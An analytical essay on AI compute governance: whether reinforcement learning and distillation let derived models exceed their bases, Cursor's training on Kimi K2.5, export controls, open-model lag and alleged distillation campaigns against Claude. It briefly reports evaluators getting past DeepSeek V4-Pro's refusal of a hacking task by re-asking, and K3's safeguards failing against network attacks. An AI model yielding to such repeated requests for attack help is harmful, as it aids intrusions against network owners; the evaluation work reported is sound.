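A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues so read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-maths problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25. The programming tests, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass, showed the same pattern.

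Distillation had a different effect. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model even at large k, so it had gained abilities that the base model lacked. But those abilities came from R1, which was the product of another training run. If reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, and distillation only passes on the teacher's abilities, derived models can't go far beyond the models they come from.

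Even then, the ceiling could be well above what a published model does in normal use. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning methods, and each left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's score with one attempt and the base model's score with 256. Closing that gap would matter for safety even if it created no new ability. An attacker can retry many times on a private copy of the software, but repeated failures on a live system may expose the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking problems. A model that could solve as many with one attempt at each would be far more dangerous.

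### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained the smallest model distilled from R1 for much longer than usual and reported that it could solve problems the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the opposite view, that every gain in single-attempt performance comes with a loss when the model is allowed more attempts.

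*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 school-maths problems that its most likely answer had previously got wrong. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so those gains came from sharpening abilities it already had. But after progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the researchers attribute a modest part of the overall improvement to better reasoning.

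Such experiments are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the base models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length. But reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems of more than 10 steps. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the base model could hardly solve at all.

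Pretraining still had to supply the basics. Zhang and colleagues set the same kind of arithmetic in a different story. Reinforcement learning didn't carry the skill over if simple examples of that story made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% it did, even for the longest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% figure won't apply to a large model trained on the web. But the experiment shows that training can add ability at the edge of what a model can already do. Zhang and colleagues suggest moving to harder problems as the model improves. If that keeps working, the base model determines where training can start without limiting how far it can go.

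*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit for problems made of several parts. Through reinforcement learning, a model that had already seen two-part problems learned to solve longer ones, but a model that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), however, argues that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of smaller tasks that the base model can already do. The disagreement matters for safety because a developer can test a base model on each part of a dangerous task, but can't test every way of combining the parts.

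Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question Yue and colleagues' interpretation of falling pass@k. In ordinary training, the model tries each problem perhaps eight times. If it succeeds even once, its estimated chance of success is 1/8 per try, which already puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256 there, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, making it worse at other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes over the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

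After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the average hid the gain. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. So a falling average doesn't prove that training added nothing. Much of the decline may come from training recipes that later developers can improve, and regulators can't count on a limit that depends on the recipe.

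### Help from teachers and tools

Combining reinforcement learning with a teacher gives the most consistent gains when models get many attempts at each problem. A few worked solutions can get training started on problems where every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. The average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts.

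A few of the starting scores are suspiciously low, so those numbers should be read with some caution. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter student of the updated R1, for which DeepSeek had reported 86% on the 2024 AIME. Cai and colleagues record 0% for it with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A tight limit on answer length could explain this. If so, some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

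But *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found the same pattern with two smaller models. On 90 AIME problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the larger model's pass@256 from 57.8% to 60.0%, while the paper's best teacher-guided method raised it to 70.0%. A developer may therefore need even less from a teacher than the thousand examples used in *s1*.

A model can also get new information from tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on what the first had found, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model 81, with 64 attempts at each question. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same training problems lowered the number to 73. Zhai and colleagues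 conclude that reinforcement learning does add abilities in this setting, but the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. That difference could easily be chance.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for a search agent built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. The trained agent did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, because the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed many more to catch up with their trained versions.

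*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that reward by itself only changes how likely a model is to produce solutions it can already reach. To create an ability, a developer has to combine reward with something that lets the model reach new solutions, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. On this view, post-training can give a model abilities its base model lacks, but only if it does more than repeat problems the base model can already solve.

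### The growing cost of reinforcement learning

If further training can raise the ceiling, its price determines who can do it. In early 2025, reinforcement learning was still a small expense. R1-Zero's run took about 4% as many chip-hours as its base model's pretraining, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, published that June, described the laboratories' spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. In July, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributed major gains in capability to this growth in compute and described the laboratories as intent on scaling it further.

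The leading laboratories rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the 2026 figures come mostly from other developers. The largest comes from Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning and other post-training of its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. One product is not enough to support the post's claim that this is the new norm at frontier laboratories.

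Smaller developers still spend far less on it. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 4,000 chip-hours for all post-training out of 250,000, or less than 2%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for the final reinforcement-learning run, about 1.4% of the hours it records for the released model, though it leaves out failed and experimental runs. The best share may depend on model size. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far too small for us to infer the right share at the frontier.

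A FLOP count also understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. The model must generate many long attempts, and chips do this less efficiently than they process text in pretraining. Epoch AI's *R&D vs Training Compute* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations.

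In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning to become prohibitive. From OpenAI's published results, he estimates that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Developers could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. A reinforcement learning run the size of R1-Zero's can grow about 25-fold before it costs as much as the pretraining, and after that, each further tenfold increase is a very large training run.

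Sharpening an open model or training it on a teacher model's outputs would then remain cheap, while going far beyond both models would take enough chips for a regulator to notice. But Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden* replies that Ord has few data points and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do some tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of extra inference compute. If the efficiency gains continue, many developers could afford a run in a few years that only a leading laboratory can afford now, and they could apply it to base models that are already public.

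## Kimi's open weights and the products built on them

Some developers can already afford a large training run of their own. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, and apparently used about three times as much compute on it as K2.5 had needed. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, had put K2.5's weights online less than two months earlier. American regulators had no authority over Moonshot's training run, but they could have regulated Cursor's.

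### From Kimi K2 to K3

Moonshot published the first K2 in July 2025. The next two models in the table are the same size, so their extra compute went into longer training.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
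| K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | perhaps 2 × 10^25 |

The figures for K2 Thinking and K2.5 are estimates by Epoch AI. The figure for K2 comes from the rule of thumb and the 15.5 trillion training tokens that Moonshot reported. For K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, gives the size but not the amount of training text. Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, and the same amount would put K3 at:

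6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is only a guess, but K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot claims that K3's design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's.

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 came close to the best closed models of the time. It scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (92.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1%). On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4%, behind Fable 5 (28.6%) and Sol (32.3%). Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth worldwide on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

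K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached step 11.

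### What Cursor added to K2.5

Cursor chose K2.5 after testing candidate base models for coding knowledge and for how efficiently they ran. It first continued the pretraining, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that imitated Cursor's own product.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a Cursor employee, Lee Robinson, as saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. If the quarter refers to all of Composer 2's training compute, Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 gives:

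total compute ≈ 4 × 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

added compute ≈ 3 × 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

If the quarter refers to pretraining alone, Cursor added even more, because its reinforcement learning was additional. The estimate is rough because Robinson gave a round number and may have been counting chip time or money instead of operations.

The next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from the K2.5 weights, and Cursor states that 85% of its total compute went into additional training. That would put the added compute at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the compute used to train K2.5.

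By contrast, training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took at most 0.07% of the compute used to pretrain its base model and cost about $3,500. At the same chip speed and rental price, Cursor's 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would take 12 million chip-hours and cost $24 million. Cursor used newer chips, so its actual cost may have been quite different, but this was clearly a large training run in its own right. Cursor could also have done without Moonshot's compute. Training an equivalent base model would have increased Cursor's compute by about a third, although Cursor would also have needed the data, time and skill.

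The added compute took Composer 2 well past its base model. Besides the jump on Cursor's in-house coding test, its score on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software bugs, is harder to judge because Cursor and Moonshot got different scores for K2.5. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's run and 73.0% in Moonshot's.

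On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 also beat Claude Opus 4.6 (61.3% to 58.2%) but not GPT-5.4 (63.9%). It also trailed GPT-5.4 on the two public tests. A derived model can therefore overtake its source and some frontier models in one field, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling on derived models.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* also provides evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Cursor found that training raised both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found a trade-off between the two in much smaller runs. The result covers only Cursor's own coding tasks, but it suggests that a large and varied run may not narrow a model the way a small one does.

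Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute on a cluster equivalent to a million H100 chips. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the run will use almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that started with free weights would then be doing the kind of training run that compute governance is meant to catch.

### Weights that nobody can recall

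Supporters and critics of open release agree that it can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses these options, because anyone can copy the weights and run them privately. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times, without having to remove the model's safety training.

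Someone who builds on published weights also no longer needs the original developer. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". But a company with its own chips could do the same work from a downloaded file, and Moonshot would have no technical way to stop it. Moonshot made this statement after others had reported that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, so a regulator can't count on builders to announce where their models come from.

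A single open-weight release can supply every developer, and Cursor had more than one to choose from. GLM-5, which Z.ai published in February 2026, scored 42.7% on Cursor's test before any extra training, compared with 36.0% for K2.5. If a regulator had stopped only Moonshot, Cursor could have started from GLM-5. Governments would have had to stop several companies to keep Cursor from getting a comparable base model.

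Advocates of compute governance can answer that all these models still came from large training runs, and that someone could have set conditions before each release. For Kimi, that would have been the Chinese government. The United States can't require a company in Beijing to test its model or keep the weights private, so its main influence is over the supply of chips.

### Export controls and a run in China

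According to its technical report on K2, Moonshot trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export controls. The United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had.

At the speed assumed above, K2.5's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training would take about 4 million H800 hours, or fewer than 2,000 chips running for three months. The same calculation gives about 6,000 chips for K3, if the guess about its training text is right. To stop runs of this size, export controls would have to prevent any one company from getting even a few thousand advanced chips, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

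Export controls can still hold a company back. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It expects export controls and China's weaker chip industry to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* claims that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. If so, a developer has already trained a model close to K2.5's level without Nvidia chips, and American controls will have less effect as Huawei's production grows.

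Even a working chip ban would not remove the follower's advantage. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times its estimate for K2.5. Yet less than six months after GPT-5's release, K2.5 came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. If that is true, K2.5 also benefited from Claude's training, which K2.5's compute estimate doesn't include.

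So the answer from compute governance is only partly right. Beijing could have put conditions on Moonshot's releases. Washington could delay or weaken the next Kimi but couldn't attach conditions to it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much delay there is between a capability in a closed model and the same capability in an open one depends on how one measures it. The usual method looks for the first closed model that was as good as the open model and compares their release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as:

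gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

K2.5's lag is sensitive to small differences in score. K2.5 has an ECI score of 148.2. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, slightly too low to count as a match, so the lag is measured from GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025. That gives a lag of 5.7 months. If K2.5 had scored one point lower, o3 would have matched it and the lag would have been 9.4 months. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.5 runs from 145 to 155, so the lag for one model doesn't mean much by itself.

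The average lag of open models is steadier. Epoch AI estimated it at 3 months in October 2025, using data going back to 2023, and at 4 months in May 2026, using only data since January. The corresponding gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were 7 and 8 points. This one-month difference is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

Several groups have measured GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and their results differ by a factor of two:

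| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The first result is yaroslavvb's, and the third is from CAISI (2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and ten runs at a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It combines the two results to estimate that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models,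 since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The gap may widen again. AISI warns that GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 measurement in which GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch AI used a different set of tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

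A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. Companies may also train their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though it adds that some private testers may have run the open models through hosting services that degrade them.

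Defenders can use the lag to fix weaknesses with closed models, but they have less time than most of these figures suggest if they don't get access to a closed model the day it is released. Once the lag ends, attacks may also be cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

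K3's debut on 16 July prompted reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the first to sign. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

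The signatories argue that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models without paying for a training run, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many outsiders look for flaws. They concede that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that closed models can also fail or leak. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

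Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product its maker can withdraw, but it is riskier for weights because other people will already have copies by the time anyone demonstrates the harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

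Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models. One of them, Fireworks AI, hosted K2.5 for Cursor. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones.

Amodei's doubt now has some support in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before they reached users. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, but here the software's openness let the attacker see the fixes before users received them. Defenders could use the same model to find the flaws first, and the experiment doesn't show which side would gain more overall.

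Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests rather than a ban. He sees chip controls as an indirect way to limit training "out of reach of US law". The tests would be a condition of release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he accepts that they would have to be global and include China.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3's weights as still due for release by 27 July. The two institutes found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such attacks. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights.

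## The distillation campaigns against Claude and other American models

The US government could not stop Moonshot from publishing K3, but American companies can decide who uses their own models. Several of them accuse Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training on those models' answers without permission. If that is true and the Chinese developers depend on those answers, American companies could slow them down by cutting off their access, even though American law doesn't reach them.

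### The accusations

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. The same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill models from OpenAI and other American laboratories, according to Defense One (2026). In June, Ofonagoro (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses. By September, Anthropic had raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million and was accusing seven Chinese laboratories (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

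| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
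| SenseTime | none | no figure |

The table doesn't give a rate of growth, because the periods differ and Anthropic can count only what it detects. The counts also include more than training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. In one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

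The American government made its own accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he blamed actors based mostly in China. He named no companies and conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

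On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, adds that the agencies object to DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data acquired this way. This is a fair objection to the cost figures of any developer that trains on another model's answers, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's data came from such answers.

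### Denials and public evidence

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story from November, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials raised the matter. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have collected Claude's answers.

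Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. Account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, for example, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. But outsiders can't check the evidence, which is in private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The government's advisory gives the accusations some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

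Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for public evidence of distillation. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents show that the practice is common and that the researchers saw no need to hide it, but they are much weaker evidence for secret campaigns with millions of exchanges.

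Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. American developers do it too. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert points out that Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly." Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" for this reason. He thinks the wrongdoing is breaking into a service or tricking a model into revealing what its developer meant to hide, and that "abuse" describes it better.

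### Four uses of a teacher's outputs

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, distinguishes four ways to benefit from a stronger model. One is training a student model to copy the stronger model's answers.

- **Synthetic data.** The teacher writes new problems, scenarios and solutions, which the developer adds to the training text. This helps because good human-written text is limited.
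- **Reasoning examples.** The teacher works through a problem step by step, and the student learns to do the same, as DeepSeek's small models did with R1's answers.
- **Data cleaning.** The teacher removes duplicates, junk and faulty reasoning from text that the developer already has.
- **Grading.** The teacher judges the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a strong model to judge whether a student has converted a large program to another programming language without breaking it.

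Anthropic describes all four. It says Alibaba collected reasoning for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, Z.ai had Claude write tasks and clean up transcripts, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers.

The last two uses make the benefit hard to measure by volume. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but thousands of them can steer a whole reinforcement-learning run. The student's training data may include none of the teacher's own writing.

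### How much the answers add

Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS quotes this estimate and argues that even a third of it would exceed the data used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, because a third of the estimate is about 8 to 21 times CNAS's own figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1 (DeepSeek's averages give 4.3 billion).

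Of the three companies, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February figures and DeepSeek for less than 1%. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they came to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than it had already produced with its own models for R1. On these figures, Claude's answers could have mattered a good deal to MiniMax but were a minor source of text for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July would be a much larger source.

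Training on this much text takes little compute. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, one pass over the higher estimate costs:

6 × 32 billion × 400 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 1.3% of K2.5's estimated training compute. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for DeepSeek's students, it comes to about 53,000 chip-hours and $107,000. Buying the answers costs far more. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million. The companies probably paid less, because they were using older models and Anthropic says such campaigns often use stolen credentials.

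The calculation weakens Anthropic's argument that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. The teacher model runs on American servers, and the student model can learn from its answers in a few weeks on a hundred or so chips. CNAS lists this among the attractions of distillation, since it leaves Chinese developers' scarce chips free for other work. But those developers still need many chips to pretrain the student and to do any serious reinforcement learning afterwards.

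Besides the models distilled from R1, Epoch AI has two pieces of evidence for its estimate that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may be several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some other tests.

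If a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's compute, and distillation makes that compute go four times as far, the company is still at a disadvantage of 2.5 to 1. In practice the gap would be somewhat wider, because the rival also distills its own large models into smaller ones and gets part of the same saving. Epoch AI's conclusion that distillation probably doesn't make up for a tenfold gap therefore seems reasonable, though a 2.5-fold gap is small enough for a good new algorithm to close.

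CNAS argues for a larger effect mostly from the companies' behaviour. They are technically strong, they compete in a harsh market, and they have gone to great trouble to get these answers, so CNAS thinks it would be a "remarkable strategic error" if the answers weren't helping them. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and it notes that China has only a small industry for the expert-written examples and training environments that American laboratories buy. This is good evidence that the answers are useful. But a few million dollars is a modest sum for these companies, and they could sensibly spend it on something that isn't the main cause of their progress.

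CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect directly. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's comparison of one Qwen model with and without R1's answers is a small version of this test, but it doesn't show how much a trillion-parameter model gains from Claude.

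Benchmark scores leave it unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. That could be because science and programming are easier to distill, or because Chinese companies work hardest on the skills that sell. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

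### Whether the students could manage alone

Chinese laboratories would probably keep improving without American models to learn from. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, and a teacher model's examples help mainly at the start. A laboratory without a teacher can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts, and repeat. This wastes compute, but R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples. It is harder to build a wide range of tasks and reliable ways to check the answers, and a developer can't get all of that from another model's transcripts.

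Laboratories can also buy examples from people. American developers pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts large sums to write out solutions, and China has many such experts. China's industry for this data may be small only because Claude's answers are cheaper, though CNAS takes its size as a sign of dependence.

The case is weaker for work that a program can't check. Reinforcement learning on a long engineering project or a legal memorandum needs a capable judge, and a laboratory whose best model judges poorly would lose more without Claude than one that trains on contest maths. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its reinforcement-learning environments. So a laboratory's "own" reinforcement learning may depend on the American model too, in ways that R1-Zero's training did not. CNAS expects the value of a strong grader to differ greatly between problems that take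 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

Cutting off distillation might even help Chinese laboratories in the long run. Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that depend on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but force its rivals to become more capable. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers similarly worried that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If so, distillation has roughly the effect the ceiling claim describes, since it keeps followers close behind the leader without helping them learn how to pass it.

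### What the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests

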